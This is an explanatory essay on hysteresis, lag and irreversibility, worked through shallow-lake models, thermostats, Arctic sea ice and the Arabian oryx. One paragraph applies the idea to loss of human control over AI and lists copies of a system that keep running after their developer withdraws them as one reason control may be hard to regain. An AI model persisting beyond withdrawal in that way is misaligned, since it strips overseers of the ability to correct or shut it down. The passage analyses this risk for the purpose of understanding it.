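# Hysteresis and irreversibility after a threshold is crossed, in lakes, ice sheets and human control over AI

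## Why undoing the cause does not always undo the effect

A system has hysteresis when its condition depends on its history as well as its present surroundings. Of two shallow lakes in the same climate, with the same amount of phosphorus flowing into them, one can be clear and full of plants and the other murky and bare because it was more polluted twenty years ago. A physicist named the effect in the 1880s while studying iron wire, engineers build it into thermostats on purpose, and ecologists and climate scientists now look for it in lakes, woodlands and ice sheets. It matters in practice because reversing the change that damaged a system may not repair it, although people tend to assume it will.

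Lake Veluwe, in the centre of the Netherlands, has unusually long records. It formed in 1957 as a by-product of land reclamation and covers about 3,000 hectares, with a mean depth of only 1.5 metres. At first the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer, and meadows of stoneworts (large algae anchored to the lake bed) covered much of it. Meanwhile, sewage works and streams from farmland carried in more and more phosphorus, which feeds floating algae. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone, cyanobacteria bloomed all year, and visibility had fallen below 20 centimetres.

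In 1979 water managers cut the phosphorus input from more than 3 grams per square metre of lake per year to about 1, and began flushing the lake in winter with low-phosphorus water. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues examined more than 30 years of monitoring data in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007). The phosphorus in the water dropped promptly to about a quarter of its peak, and so did the algae, but the water stayed murky. Stoneworts came back only around 1990, and only in the shallowest parts. The lake as a whole was not clear until 1996, 17 years after the cut.

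In 1969, when phosphorus was rising, the water held more than 0.20 milligrams per litre and stoneworts still grew over a considerable area. In 1985, when phosphorus was falling, the water held about half as much and there were no stoneworts. The 1969 comparison is open to question, since the stoneworts were already in decline and may have been dying slowly at a concentration that was too high for them. The figures for the early 1960s are also rough, because Ibelings and colleagues had to infer the stonewort cover from counts of the birds that eat it. They say that field data alone cannot formally establish cause and effect, but they found the same mismatch between the rising and falling phases in water clarity, stoneworts and zebra mussels.

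Old phosphorus leaking from the mud delays recovery in many lakes, but it played a small part in Lake Veluwe, partly because the flushing replaced the water quickly. The main cause there was loose mud that had built up on the bottom during the polluted years. Wind and bream (fish that root about in the bottom for food) kept stirring it up because no plants held it down, and plants could not grow because the cloudy water let too little light reach the bottom. After 1979 this suspended matter accounted for more than four times as much of the loss of light as the algae did. Fishing seems to have broken the cycle. Between 1993 and 1998 commercial boats took out a large part of the bream, and the stoneworts spread into deeper water.

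### States, drivers and two thresholds

The *state* of a system is the condition that people care about, here the clarity of the water. The *driver* is the outside condition that pushes the state, here the phosphorus coming in. In *Alternative stable states in ecology*, Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003) count a quantity as a driver, which they call a parameter, if the state affects it slowly or not at all. In their example, fishing pressure is a driver of the fish stock if boats take the same catch however many fish are left, but it is part of the system if crews respond quickly to a shrinking stock, and a model then has to calculate fishing pressure and fish stock together.

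A *feedback* is an effect that a system's state has on its own further change. Negative feedback opposes a change. For example, as algae multiply, they use up the dissolved phosphorus and shade one another, which slows their growth. Positive feedback reinforces a change, whether the change is good or bad. Underwater plants make the water clearer because they keep sediment settled, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. Clearer water then lets more plants grow. The same loop can also run in reverse, with the loss of plants making the water murkier and the murkier water reducing plant growth further.

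A *stable state* is one that a system returns to after a small disturbance while the driver stays fixed. For example, after Lake Veluwe had recovered, large-scale dredging and record rainfall clouded its water in 2002, but the water was clear again from 2003, once the dredging was over. The lake was hard to clear in the 1980s because its murky state was stable too. A system with two stable states at the same value of the driver has *bistability*.

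Suppose phosphorus rises slowly in a clear lake. Plants keep the water clearer, so they can survive at phosphorus levels that would make a lake without plants murky. Eventually the bottom gets too dark and the plants die. Without them, the water suddenly becomes much murkier. The phosphorus level at which this happens is the *collapse threshold*. Now suppose phosphorus falls again. With no plants to clear the water, phosphorus must fall below the collapse threshold before enough light reaches the bottom for plants to grow back. The level at which they can return is the *recovery threshold*. Between the two thresholds, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on which state it was in before. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) expresses the same reasoning in a short equation.

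Scheffer and colleagues warn against inferring hysteresis from a sudden change alone. Some systems respond very steeply around a critical level of the driver but follow the same curve back when the driver returns to its earlier level; deep lakes may be like this. A weak positive feedback makes the response steeper without producing a second stable state, so an argument for hysteresis has to show that the feedback is strong enough, not just that it exists.

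### The thermostat

The simplest device with this sort of memory hangs on the wall of many houses. Dennis Bernstein, answering a reader's question in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), describes a thermostat set to 70 °F. The furnace comes on when the temperature drops to 68 and goes off when it rises to 72. Someone who knows only that the house is at 70 cannot tell whether the furnace is running. They would also need to know whether the house has been warming up or cooling down. The temperature is the driver here and the furnace, on or off, is the state. (In a real house the furnace also heats the rooms, so the temperature is not strictly an outside condition, but ignoring this does no harm to the example.)

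Engineers deliberately leave a gap between the temperatures at which a thermostat switches on and off. If it switched at exactly 70, every draught could turn the furnace on or off. Morris's *What is Hysteresis?* gives the general rule for a switch with centre *s* and offset *r*. The switch flips at *s* + *r* as the input rises and flips back at *s* − *r* as the input falls. Between those points, it stays as it was. For the thermostat, *s* is 70 and *r* is 2. If *r* is zero, the switch's state no longer depends on its history, and the rapid switching returns.

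"Memory" can mislead, because the thermostat carries forward only the position of one switch rather than a record of past temperatures. Similarly, past phosphorus continued to affect Lake Veluwe through the lake's physical state: missing plants, loose mud and a lot of bream. Further cuts in phosphorus were therefore a slow way to deal with the problem, and catching fish appears to have been a faster one.

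A thermostat is also easy to switch back, because both of its switching points lie within the ordinary range of room temperatures. In other systems, the recovery point can be out of reach. Morris describes a genetic switch made of two genes that repress each other. Raising the dose of a chemical called IPTG to about 40 micromoles per litre makes the output of one protein jump to a high level, and the output stays high when the dose comes down again. In the mathematical model, the switch would recover only at a dose below zero, which is impossible. The change is therefore *irreversible by the driver alone* (here, the IPTG dose), though the experimenters can turn the switch off by raising the temperature.

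### A word for lagging that is not about time

The term "hysteresis" comes from James Alfred Ewing, who was working at the University of Tokyo. He had been hanging weights on a stretched iron wire and removing them while he measured its thermoelectric quality (roughly, the voltage it produces when one end is hotter than the other). The readings for the same load differed depending on whether he was adding or removing weight, so the two curves enclosed a wide area between them. In a manuscript dated 7 March 1882, *On effects of retentiveness in the magnetisation of iron and steel*, Ewing proposed to look for the same effect in magnetised iron and mentioned that he had introduced the word in a recent paper. That paper was *On the production of transient electric currents in iron and steel conductors*, about the currents produced by twisting a magnetised wire, which the Royal Society heard on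 17 November 1881. Morris dates the first mention to 1885, about four years too late.

Ewing took the word "hysteresis" from a Greek verb meaning to lag behind, and it has caused confusion ever since. In the 1885 paper, which Morris quotes, he was careful to call the lagging "a static phenomenon". Changing the load faster or slower made no noticeable difference to it, and the reading did not drift when he held the load constant. The wire had settled and was not still moving toward some other value.

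Many popular explanations confuse hysteresis with delay. Julius Garbe, on the European Geosciences Union's blog, introduces hysteresis as a response with a time delay, although the ice-sheet simulations he goes on to describe are designed to keep delay out of the result. They change the temperature by 0.0001 °C a year, or 1 °C every 10,000 years, so that the ice stays as close to equilibrium as possible. Bernstein calls the name a misnomer and offers a test, which is to plot the state against the driver as the driver rises and falls, then repeat the cycle more and more slowly. The loop on the plot narrows to a single line if the system is merely slow, but stays open however slow the cycle is if the system has hysteresis.

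### Valleys that change shape

Most explanations of hysteresis use a picture of a ball on a hilly surface. Each position on the surface is a possible state of the system, and the ball marks the actual one. The ball rolls downhill without momentum, as if through treacle, and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, so each valley is a stable state. Beisner and colleagues point out that the steepness of a valley's sides determines how fast the ball returns after a nudge, while the valley's width determines how big a nudge the ball can take without ending up in the next valley.

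The ball can change valleys because something pushes it over the hill or because the surface changes underneath it. In practice the two often work together. Lake Apopka in Florida had been taking in nutrients from the farmland around it when a hurricane tore out its water plants in 1947, and Scheffer and colleagues think the storm probably triggered the collapse of the lake's water quality. If so, the nutrients shrank the valley and the storm pushed the ball over the hill. Ecologists have argued about how much the storm contributed, and Ibelings and colleagues cite the counter-argument that wind had not been enough to turn the lake turbid before the nutrients built up.

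Most drawings of the ball and valleys show a single fixed surface. Only pushes can change the state on such a surface, because there is no driver to raise or lower, so, as Beisner and colleagues note, it has no direct analogue of hysteresis. Showing hysteresis requires redrawing the surface for each value of the driver, which Scheffer and colleagues do for five values. With little phosphorus there is one valley, for clear water. As phosphorus rises, a second valley opens for murky water and the first shrinks. At the collapse threshold the first valley vanishes and the ball rolls into the second. When phosphorus falls again, the clear valley reappears, but a hill keeps the ball in the murky one. The ball stays there until the murky valley vanishes at the recovery threshold or something lifts the ball over the hill, which is more or less what the fishing boats did in Lake Veluwe.

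The redrawn picture also explains why collapses tend to surprise people. As the valley shrinks, the ball stays at or near the bottom, so anyone who measures only the state of the system sees little change. The water in a lake close to its collapse threshold can be about as clear as it was years before.

To explain when restoring the driver fails to restore the state, we have to distinguish between a system that is recovering slowly, one that needs a different intervention to recover, and one that is stuck permanently. Lakes and ice sheets are useful examples because researchers have measured lakes for decades and simulated many thousands of years of ice sheet change.

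Loss of human control over AI may also be hard to reverse. Here the state would be people's ability to direct AI systems, and the driver would be the amount and capability of AI in use. If control responds smoothly, a society that finds it has gone too far can return to last year's level of AI and regain last year's level of control. If control behaves like the water in Lake Veluwe, returning to that level of AI will not be enough to restore it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term "loss of control" to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* limits it to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Both definitions assume that return is difficult, so they cannot settle whether it would be. Return could be difficult for several reasons: people may have lost the skills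 to do without AI, switching back may cost more than carrying on, or copies of a system may keep running after its developer has withdrawn it. The complication that Beisner and colleagues raise about fishing boats also applies, because the amount of AI in use counts as a driver only as long as people can still decide to reduce it.

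## How one system comes to have two thresholds

Plants, loose mud, wind and bream all helped to keep Lake Veluwe murky, but a system can have two thresholds with far fewer parts. One equation for one quantity is enough. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, used such an equation to work out how much phosphorus pollution is worth accepting when the lake may not recover. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, rescale it so that only two adjustable numbers remain:

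dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here the state, x, is the phosphorus in the water, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The driver, a, is the phosphorus coming in from the land. The term bx is the loss, as phosphorus sinks to the bottom, flows out or ends up in other living things. Loss is proportional to x, so water with twice as much phosphorus loses it twice as fast.

The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that the mud releases back into the water. It is only 0.01 when x is 0.1, but it reaches 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.9 when x is 3, and it never exceeds 1. The curve is therefore S-shaped, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The survey *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021) attributes this shape to the sediment, which stores phosphorus up to a critical level and then releases it rapidly until the release levels off.

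The equation has no units because Mäler and colleagues express every quantity relative to the recycling. At x = 1, phosphorus is at the level where recycling runs at half its maximum rate. The value a is the input divided by that maximum rate, and b is the loss rate times the phosphorus level at x = 1, divided by the same maximum. A lake with a low b either loses phosphorus slowly or has mud that releases a lot of it back into the water.

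Recycling played only a small part in Lake Veluwe, but the equation shows what any such feedback must do to produce two thresholds, and it gives numerical values for both.

### Where the lake can settle

An equilibrium is a value of x at which dx/dt is zero, so that input plus recycling exactly equals loss. Setting the equation to zero and rearranging gives

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²)

Multiplying through by 1 + x² turns this into a cubic equation in x, which has at most three solutions. With b = 0.52 and a = 0.05 it has all three, at x = 0.126, 0.579 and 1.314.

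The equilibrium at 0.579 is unstable. At x = 0.5 the equation gives a rate of −0.010, so phosphorus falls towards 0.126. At x = 0.7 the rate is +0.015, so phosphorus rises towards 1.314. A lake at exactly 0.579 would stay there, but the slightest disturbance would send it towards one of the other two equilibria. Those at 0.126 (clear) and 1.314 (murky) are stable, because the lake returns to them from both sides.

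The unstable equilibrium separates the two stable states. A lake never settles there, but which side of it the lake is on determines the state it ends up in. In the picture of the ball and the valleys, the unstable equilibrium is the top of the hill.

The two stable lakes receive the same input of phosphorus from the land, but recycling supplies about 24% of the phosphorus entering the water in the clear lake and 93% in the murky lake. Cutting the input is a weak remedy for the murky lake because the land supplies only 7% of the phosphorus entering its water.

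### The fold

On a graph of dx/dt against x for the same lake, the curve starts above zero, dips below it at x = 0.126, comes back above it at 0.579 and goes below it for good at 1.314. Raising the input a adds the same amount to dx/dt at every x, so the whole curve moves up without changing shape. The dip gets shallower, and its two edges, the clear equilibrium and the dividing line, move towards each other. At a = 0.07 they are at 0.236 and 0.401. At a = 0.0735 they meet at 0.314, where the bottom of the dip just touches zero. With any more input, the dip no longer reaches zero, both equilibria disappear, and the lake can settle only in the murky state.

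Mathematicians call each threshold a *fold* or *saddle-node bifurcation*. A bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of equilibria as an input changes. "Fold" describes the graph of equilibria against input, which Scheffer and colleagues draw as a curve that bends back on itself, so that a vertical line through the middle crosses it three times. "Saddle" refers to the unstable equilibrium in systems with more than one variable, which attracts from some directions and repels in others.

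The folds are easy to locate. The bottom of the dip is where the slope of the curve is zero, which happens when

b = 2x/(1 + x²)²

The right-hand side is the slope of the recycling curve, so a fold occurs where a little extra phosphorus in the water increases recycling and loss by the same amount. For b = 0.52, this happens at x = 0.314 and x = 0.960. Putting those values into the equation for a gives thresholds of a = 0.0735 for collapse and a = 0.0196 for recovery.

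As the input to this lake increases slowly from zero, phosphorus in the water (x) rises gradually to 0.314. Just past the collapse threshold, it climbs to about 1.44 with almost no further change in input. Returning the input to 0.07 or 0.05 leaves the lake murky. The murky equilibrium meets the dividing line and disappears only when the input falls below 0.0196, about 27% of its level at the collapse, and x then drops from 0.960 to 0.041.

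The deep cut can be temporary, though. Once the lake is clear, the input can go back up to 0.05 and the lake will settle at 0.126, the clear equilibrium for that input. Scheffer and colleagues describe something similar in the woodlands of Botswana and Tanzania. From the 1890s, cattle plague and elephant hunting kept grazers scarce for a few decades, which let seedlings grow into trees. Grazers could not remove the woodland afterwards, because they easily kill seedlings but not adult trees.

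### Three kinds of lake

Whether a lake behaves like this depends on b. The slope of the recycling curve, 2x/(1 + x²)², is zero at x = 0, rises to a peak of 3√3/8 (about 0.650) at x = 1/√3 (about 0.577), and then declines. If b is larger than this peak slope, adding phosphorus always increases loss more than it increases recycling. The dip then never forms, there are no folds, and each input has exactly one equilibrium.

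If b is below 0.650 there are two folds, but the recovery fold may lie at an input below zero, which nobody can reach. Setting a to zero shows when this happens. Apart from x = 0, the equilibria then satisfy b = x/(1 + x²), and the right-hand side peaks at 0.5, when x = 1. If b is below 0.5, the lake therefore has a murky equilibrium even when no phosphorus comes in.

| Loss rate b | Collapse threshold | Recovery threshold | Cut from the collapse level needed for recovery |
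| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | none | none | the lake follows the same curve back |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | −0.053 | no cut is enough |

The negative number in the last row means that the murky state disappears only if people continuously remove phosphorus from the lake. If they merely stop the input, the lake stays murky and settles at x = 1.595. In the terms used for the genetic switch, the collapse is irreversible, because cutting the input alone cannot undo it.

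Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock define the three classes in words. A lake is *reversible* if recovery is immediate and proportional to the cut in phosphorus, *hysteretic* if recovery takes extreme cuts for a period of time, and *irreversible* if the lake cannot recover through cuts in phosphorus alone. These definitions do not match the equation perfectly. A lake with b = 0.60 is hysteretic, but it needs a cut of only 12% to recover, which is hardly extreme. A reversible lake also need not respond in proportion. With b = 0.70, raising the input by 7%, from 0.15 to 0.16, raises the phosphorus in the water by 37%, from 0.50 to 0.68. The lake is still reversible because returning the input to 0.15 undoes the rise.

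The required cut is also very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.60 to 0.52 changes the lake from one that recovers after a modest cut to one that needs its input cut by almost three quarters to recover. Mäler and colleagues say that estimates of the underlying quantities vary considerably from lake to lake, so it may be hard to tell which row of the table applies to a real lake.

Monitoring a lake gives less warning of collapse than one might hope. In *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018) simulated a lake whose collapse is irreversible, added measurement error to its phosphorus readings and tested how well four statistical methods could predict a collapse from them. They deliberately started every method with an overestimate of how much pollution the lake could take. The methods' estimates improved fastest near the collapse, which is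 late for a warning. One method's estimate came close to the true probability of collapse only after the readings already showed a strong signal of it.

Whether the change is "irreversible" also depends on how long the phosphorus in the mud lasts, and the one-line equation treats the mud as a source that never runs down. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, added a second equation for the phosphorus in the sediment. With this equation, a very large pulse of pollution can fill the mud with so much phosphorus that the lake stays murky even at zero input, but the store gradually shrinks and the clear state eventually returns. In the one-line equation, this would appear as a rise in b, because maximum recycling is in b's denominator. The rise can be very slow. In *Time scale of resilience loss*, which uses a similar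 pair of equations, permanent burial removes 0.1% of the sediment's phosphorus a year, while 70% of the phosphorus in the water settles to the bottom annually.

### Moving the state instead of the driver

So far the only remedy has been to change a, but moving x across the dividing line also works. In the lake with b = 0.52 and a = 0.05, the murky equilibrium is at 1.314 and the dividing line is at 0.579. A single removal of a little more than 56% of the phosphorus in the water puts x on the clear side, and x then falls to 0.126 without further help or any change in the input.

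The push can be smaller if the input is lower. At a = 0.03, the murky state is at 1.165 and the dividing line is at exactly 0.75, so removing 36% is enough. At a = 0.02, just above the recovery threshold, removing 8% is enough. A manager who cannot cut the input to 0.0196 can therefore cut it part of the way and then push the state below the dividing line. Above the collapse threshold, no push works for long, because there is no clear state for the lake to settle in. Scheffer and colleagues give the same condition for "shock therapy", the temporary removal of a large share of a lake's fish. In whole-lake experiments, it brought back lasting clear water if the nutrient level was not too high.

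An irreversible lake can recover in this way too. With b = 0.45 and no input, the dividing line is at 0.627, so a lake at 1.595 needs to lose about 61% of its phosphorus. The equation rules out recovery by cutting a alone, but it allows recovery by lowering x directly or by changing b. Mäler and colleagues write that only a change in b can restore such a lake, for example by releasing a certain type of fish, which is right if x is not lowered directly.

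A single variable can only be pushed up or down, but real lakes have many variables, and changing the wrong one may achieve nothing. Amemiya, Enomoto and colleagues (2005), in *Lake restoration in terms of ecological resilience*, simulated a more detailed lake under conditions where both the clear and the murky state were stable. Reducing the fish that eat tiny grazing animals could not switch the lake to clear water, and the most effective way to do it was to remove algae and dead organic matter directly. Someone can therefore know that a second stable state exists without knowing how to reach it. This result comes from one model and does not contradict the experiments in which removing fish worked.

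### Tipping before the fold

An accidental push can also move a lake in the wrong direction. In the lake with b = 0.52, the clear equilibrium is 0.453 below the dividing line at a = 0.05, but only 0.165 below it at a = 0.07. If a storm washed in enough phosphorus to raise x by 0.2, the lake would clear again at the lower input. At the higher input, it would turn murky and stay murky after the storm water had gone, even though the regular input was still 5% below the collapse threshold.

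This is *noise-induced tipping*, a change of state caused by random shocks while the original state is still stable. Scheffer and colleagues call the size of the valley "resilience", which in this equation is the distance from the clear state to the dividing line. In their Caribbean example, two shocks hit the same reefs. After a hurricane extensively damaged them in the early 1980s, sea urchins grazed the algae off the bare patches and coral grew back. A disease then killed most of the urchins. Overfishing had already removed the fish that might have grazed in their place, and the algae took over.

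Random shocks can push a lake from clear to murky or back again. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) uses a version of the lake equation with a steeper recycling curve, which has a clear state at 0.537, a murky state at 1.491 and a dividing line at 0.971. The murky state is slightly further from the line, so equal shocks are somewhat less likely to be large enough to clear the lake than to turn it murky.

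Small shocks can also add up. One pulse of 0.3 does not tip the lake at b = 0.52 and a = 0.05, but two in quick succession raise x from 0.126 to about 0.73, well past the line. If the lake has time to recover between them, the same two pulses do not tip it. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) works out, for a similar lake model, which combinations of pulse size and frequency keep the lake clear and which tip it.

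It is therefore risky to run a system close to its collapse threshold, but there can be good economic reasons to do so. Mäler and colleagues balance the value of farming against that of clean water for a lake with b = 0.60. With the weights they choose, the best constant input is 0.1, which is 2% below the collapse threshold of 0.1021. At that input, the clear state is at one third and the dividing line is at one half, so any shock of more than about 0.17 turns the lake murky. Their calculation includes no shocks. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock found that the best input is usually lower when the calculation allows for variable weather, delays in carrying out policy or uncertainty about the lake.

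A lake can still tip when its manager allows for shocks. In one simulation by Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, the manager knows the lake perfectly and farmers obey at once, but rainfall and other disturbances remain random. The clear state vanishes when about 83% of farms use a lot of phosphorus. The manager would choose 77% if he ignored the randomness, but chooses 55% when he takes it into account, and some shocks are still large enough to tip the lake. They caution that this is a numerical example, but the reason the risk remains is general. The manager maximises average value, and profits in the years between collapses can outweigh the losses from an occasional collapse.

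### What the feedback has to do

In their general version of the equation, Scheffer and colleagues write the last term as r·f(x), where r is the strength of the feedback and f(x) = xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ) is an S-shaped function that switches on around x = h, with a steepness set by p. The lake equation is the case with r = 1, h = 1 and p = 2. The general equation can also describe a landscape turning to desert, where x is bare soil, a is the destruction of vegetation, b is the rate at which plants recolonise and r is erosion by wind and runoff. Researchers have used a similar equation to describe how human skill fades when AI does the work.

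Scheffer and colleagues state that a lake can have two stable states only if the steepest slope of r·f(x) is greater than b. Some positive feedbacks don't meet this condition. Suppose a lake has b = 0.52 and its mud releases phosphorus in proportion to x, at a rate of 0.26x. The recycling would cancel half the loss, so the lake would hold twice as much phosphorus at every input as it would without recycling. This feedback is substantial, but the equation becomes a − 0.26x, which has one equilibrium for each input and therefore no hysteresis. If the proportion were greater than b, phosphorus would grow without limit, so there would still be no second stable state.

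A feedback can also meet the condition without producing hysteresis. With p = 1, the recycling curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. Its steepest slope is 1, above 0.52, yet the equation has only one equilibrium at any positive input, always a murky one. Two stable states need a feedback that is weak at first, then stronger than the loss, then weak again. The weak start allows a clear state to exist, and the levelling off keeps the murky state bounded. The boundaries between the three kinds of lake also depend on the curve's shape. For p = 8, the value in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, they lie at b = 0.69 and 2.03 instead of 0.50 and 0.65.

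Garnier, Hulot and Petchey (2020), in *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*, tried to test the role of feedback strength directly, which they say no experiment had done. They kept communities of bacteria and single-celled predators and prey in jars. The organisms use up oxygen, and the oxygen level affects how they live. This feedback was weak in open jars, where outside air replaced the oxygen, and strong in sealed ones. Three intermediate treatments received measured doses of air. The researchers warmed all the jars from 15 to 25 °C over 30 days, held them there for a week and cooled them at the same rate. The more tightly closed the jar, the more its condition at a given temperature differed between warming and cooling.

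That agrees with the theory, but Garnier and colleagues found no evidence that stronger feedback produced more distinct states, and they list several limitations of their study. Sealing a jar changes how quickly its oxygen recovers as well as how strong the feedback is, so part of the gap between warming and cooling could be due to delay. To separate the two effects, they ran their computer simulations at two speeds, one a hundred times slower than the other, but they ran the jar experiment at only one speed.

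## Hysteresis, slow recovery and true irreversibility told apart

When damage persists after people reverse its cause, hysteresis is only one possible explanation. The system may be slow to recover, which Garnier and colleagues could not rule out for their jars. Some of the cause may remain, or the old state may be gone for good. The right response depends on the explanation and could be to wait, reduce the cause further, try something else or give up, so it helps to rule out the explanations in order.

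### Five tests

A system's failure to recover is evidence of hysteresis only if the driver has returned to its old value. A sewage works may have cut its phosphorus while farms upstream increased theirs, and a fishing ban achieves little if nobody enforces it. A second driver may also have changed. A fish stock that stays small after fishing stops may be living in warmer water than before, and its size could depend only on the current catch and temperature, with no hysteresis.

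*Would the old state return if one waited?* If so, the system has a *lag*. In the simplest kind, the state closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each year:

dx/dt = (x₀ − x)/τ

Here x₀ is the equilibrium state for the present value of the driver, and τ is the response time. After one response time, 37% of the initial gap between the system and x₀ is left, and after three, 5% is left. If τ is 30 years, 72% is left after a decade, and an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the system will not recover.

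*Would the old state return at some lower value of the driver?* If waiting at the old value is not enough but a deeper cut works, the system has hysteresis, like the lake with b = 0.52. ("Lower" means further away from the damage. For a forest that died of drought, it would mean more rain than before.)

*Would another intervention bring it back?* If no attainable value of the driver restores the system, the change is irreversible by the driver alone, as with the genetic switch that only a change of temperature could turn off. Other interventions are worth looking for even when a lower value would restore it, as the bream fishing in Lake Veluwe suggests.

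If nothing remains from which the old state could be rebuilt, the system is in an *absorbing state*, a term from the theory of random processes for a state that a process can enter but never leave. Extinction is the standard example. In the simplest population models, growth is proportional to the number of animals, so a population of zero stays at zero even if hunting stops.

An absorbing state need not be stable in the way that a murky lake is. In the same models, a few released animals are enough to start the numbers growing away from zero. The push can be tiny, but there has to be an animal somewhere to release. (Species that breed or defend themselves only in large groups need a bigger release.)

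| Diagnosis | What brings the old state back | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver not restored | Finishing the job | A lake whose sewage input has fallen while its farm runoff has risen |
| Lag | Time | A lake whose mud leaks old phosphorus for some years and then runs out |
| Hysteresis | A lower value of the driver, at least for a while | The lake with b = 0.52, which collapses at 0.0735 and recovers at 0.0196 |
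| Irreversible by the driver alone | A different intervention | The genetic switch, which stays on at a zero dose and goes off with heat |
| Absorbing state | Nothing | An extinct species with no surviving animals or usable cells |

### What one attempt at recovery can prove

A lake that is still murky ten years after a phosphorus cut could fit any row of the table except the last. Even if the lake does have hysteresis, a failed attempt to restore it can lead to a wrong estimate of the recovery threshold.

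Suppose the lake with b = 0.52 is murky at an input of 0.05, with x = 1.314. Cutting the input to either 0.01 or 0.019 clears it, because both are below the recovery threshold. But x takes almost five times as long to fall to 0.2 with the cut to 0.019 as with the cut to 0.01. Around x = 0.96, recycling replaces nearly all of the phosphorus that the water loses, so x hardly changes. The lake spends most of its recovery near that value and looks as if it has settled. A manager who gave up then would wrongly conclude that 0.019 was not low enough.

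One recovery doesn't disprove hysteresis either. If the same lake had started at an input of 0.01, collapsed at 0.08 and then gone back to 0.01, it would have cleared with no cut below the original value. Its hysteresis would show only if the input stopped partway down, for example at 0.05. In *Transition to a much warmer climate for the global ocean*, Mathiot, Jourdain and colleagues simulated the seas around Antarctica for 55 years under the atmosphere of a very hot 23rd century, then switched the atmosphere back to present-day conditions. The water on the continental shelf had warmed by 4 to 5 °C in many places, and it recovered in about 40 years. They say the switch may have been big enough to jump across a range with two stable states, in which case the recovery would not have revealed the hysteresis.

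Better evidence comes from starting two copies of the system at the same value of the driver, one in each state. If the copies remain in different states for much longer than the response time, the system has two stable states. Modellers can do this easily, but it can't be done with a single real lake such as Lake Veluwe. Bernstein's test, which repeats the cycle more slowly, also helps.

### Arctic summer sea ice

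The sea ice that survives the Arctic summer is a good test of these distinctions because it has a strong positive feedback and many people expected it to have a tipping point. According to the *Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate-science panel, snow and ice reflect up to about 80% of the sunlight that hits them, while the planet as a whole reflects about 30%. Open water absorbs much more of the sun's heat than ice does, so losing ice causes more melting. In simple models of the planet's heat balance, this feedback can produce two stable states for polar ice. Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, caution that those results depend strongly on how the models represent large-scale processes, so they used a full simulation of atmosphere and ocean.

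In their reference run, the Arctic warms through the 21st century and, from 2070 onwards, usually has no ice left by the end of summer. They then turned all of the northern hemisphere's sea ice into sea water on 1 July. They chose that date to make the feedback as strong as possible, because ice removed earlier in the year would have refrozen at once, and removing it later would have left the water less time to absorb sunlight. They did this three times around each of five dates, from 1980 to 2060.

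The ocean stayed open for months, with no significant ice before November. The ice then came back quickly. September ice cover was normal for the period by the fifth year in the 1980 runs, the fourth year in the 2000 runs and the second year in the 2020 and 2040 runs.

The ice recovered because the ocean lost its extra heat in the colder months. In the 2020 runs, the open water absorbed about 25 watts per square metre of extra sunlight in summer. By November it was losing almost 40 watts per square metre more than usual to the air, since there was little ice to insulate it. The warmer air radiated more heat to space and drew in less from the south. Thin ice also grows much faster than thick ice. Over a whole year, these negative feedbacks were stronger than the positive feedback from the extra sunlight. Tietsche and colleagues concluded that a tipping point for summer ice is unlikely.

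Their experiment changed the state of the system, but not the driver, to see whether the system would recover. The result is good evidence that a push of that size does not move the system into a second stable state, though it comes from one fairly coarse model. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the climate warmed for a long time and then returned to its old state, because the extra heat in their runs stayed in the top 50 metres of the ocean, and many decades of warming would send it deeper.

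More recent simulations raise carbon dioxide and then lower it again. In *Regionally-Dependent Arctic Sea Ice Recovery to CO₂ Removal*, Cajada, Son and colleagues (2025) ran one model many times, quadrupling carbon dioxide and then returning it to its starting level. The ice recovered overall, but more slowly than it had declined. In *Incomplete Arctic Sea‐Ice Recovery Under CO2 Removal*, Yu, Screen and colleagues (2025) compared several models and found incomplete recovery in most. In a conference summary of the work, Yu and colleagues call the loss "not fully reversible".

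These results don't necessarily contradict Tietsche and colleagues, because a lag would produce the same results. If the ice responds late to changes in carbon dioxide, there will be less ice at a given carbon dioxide level when the level is falling than when it was rising, and some ice will still be missing when carbon dioxide returns to its starting level. Hysteresis could produce this too. To tell the two apart, modellers would have to hold carbon dioxide at its starting level and see whether the missing ice returns.

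It is also doubtful that the driver was fully restored. In the models that Yu and colleagues compared, some Arctic warming remained after the carbon dioxide had gone, and ice responds to warmth rather than to carbon dioxide. This evidence isn't conclusive, because missing ice itself warms the Arctic. Still, a slow ocean and a lagging ice cover explain all of these results, so we don't yet need to suppose that summer ice has two stable states.

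### Extinct in the wild

The Arabian oryx is a white desert antelope. Hunters killed the last known wild ones in 1972, but zoos and private collections had built up a breeding herd. Conservationists began releasing animals in Oman in 1982. Poaching returned in the 1990s, and the new herd shrank sharply.

For the wild population, 1972 looks like an absorbing state, because even a permanent end to hunting could not have brought the oryx back. For the species as a whole, the loss was only irreversible by the driver alone, because there were captive animals left to release. The diagnosis therefore depends on whether the system includes the captive herd, which is easy to leave out of a model of the desert. The second decline was a failure of the first test, because hunting had returned even though the release had supplied the missing animals.

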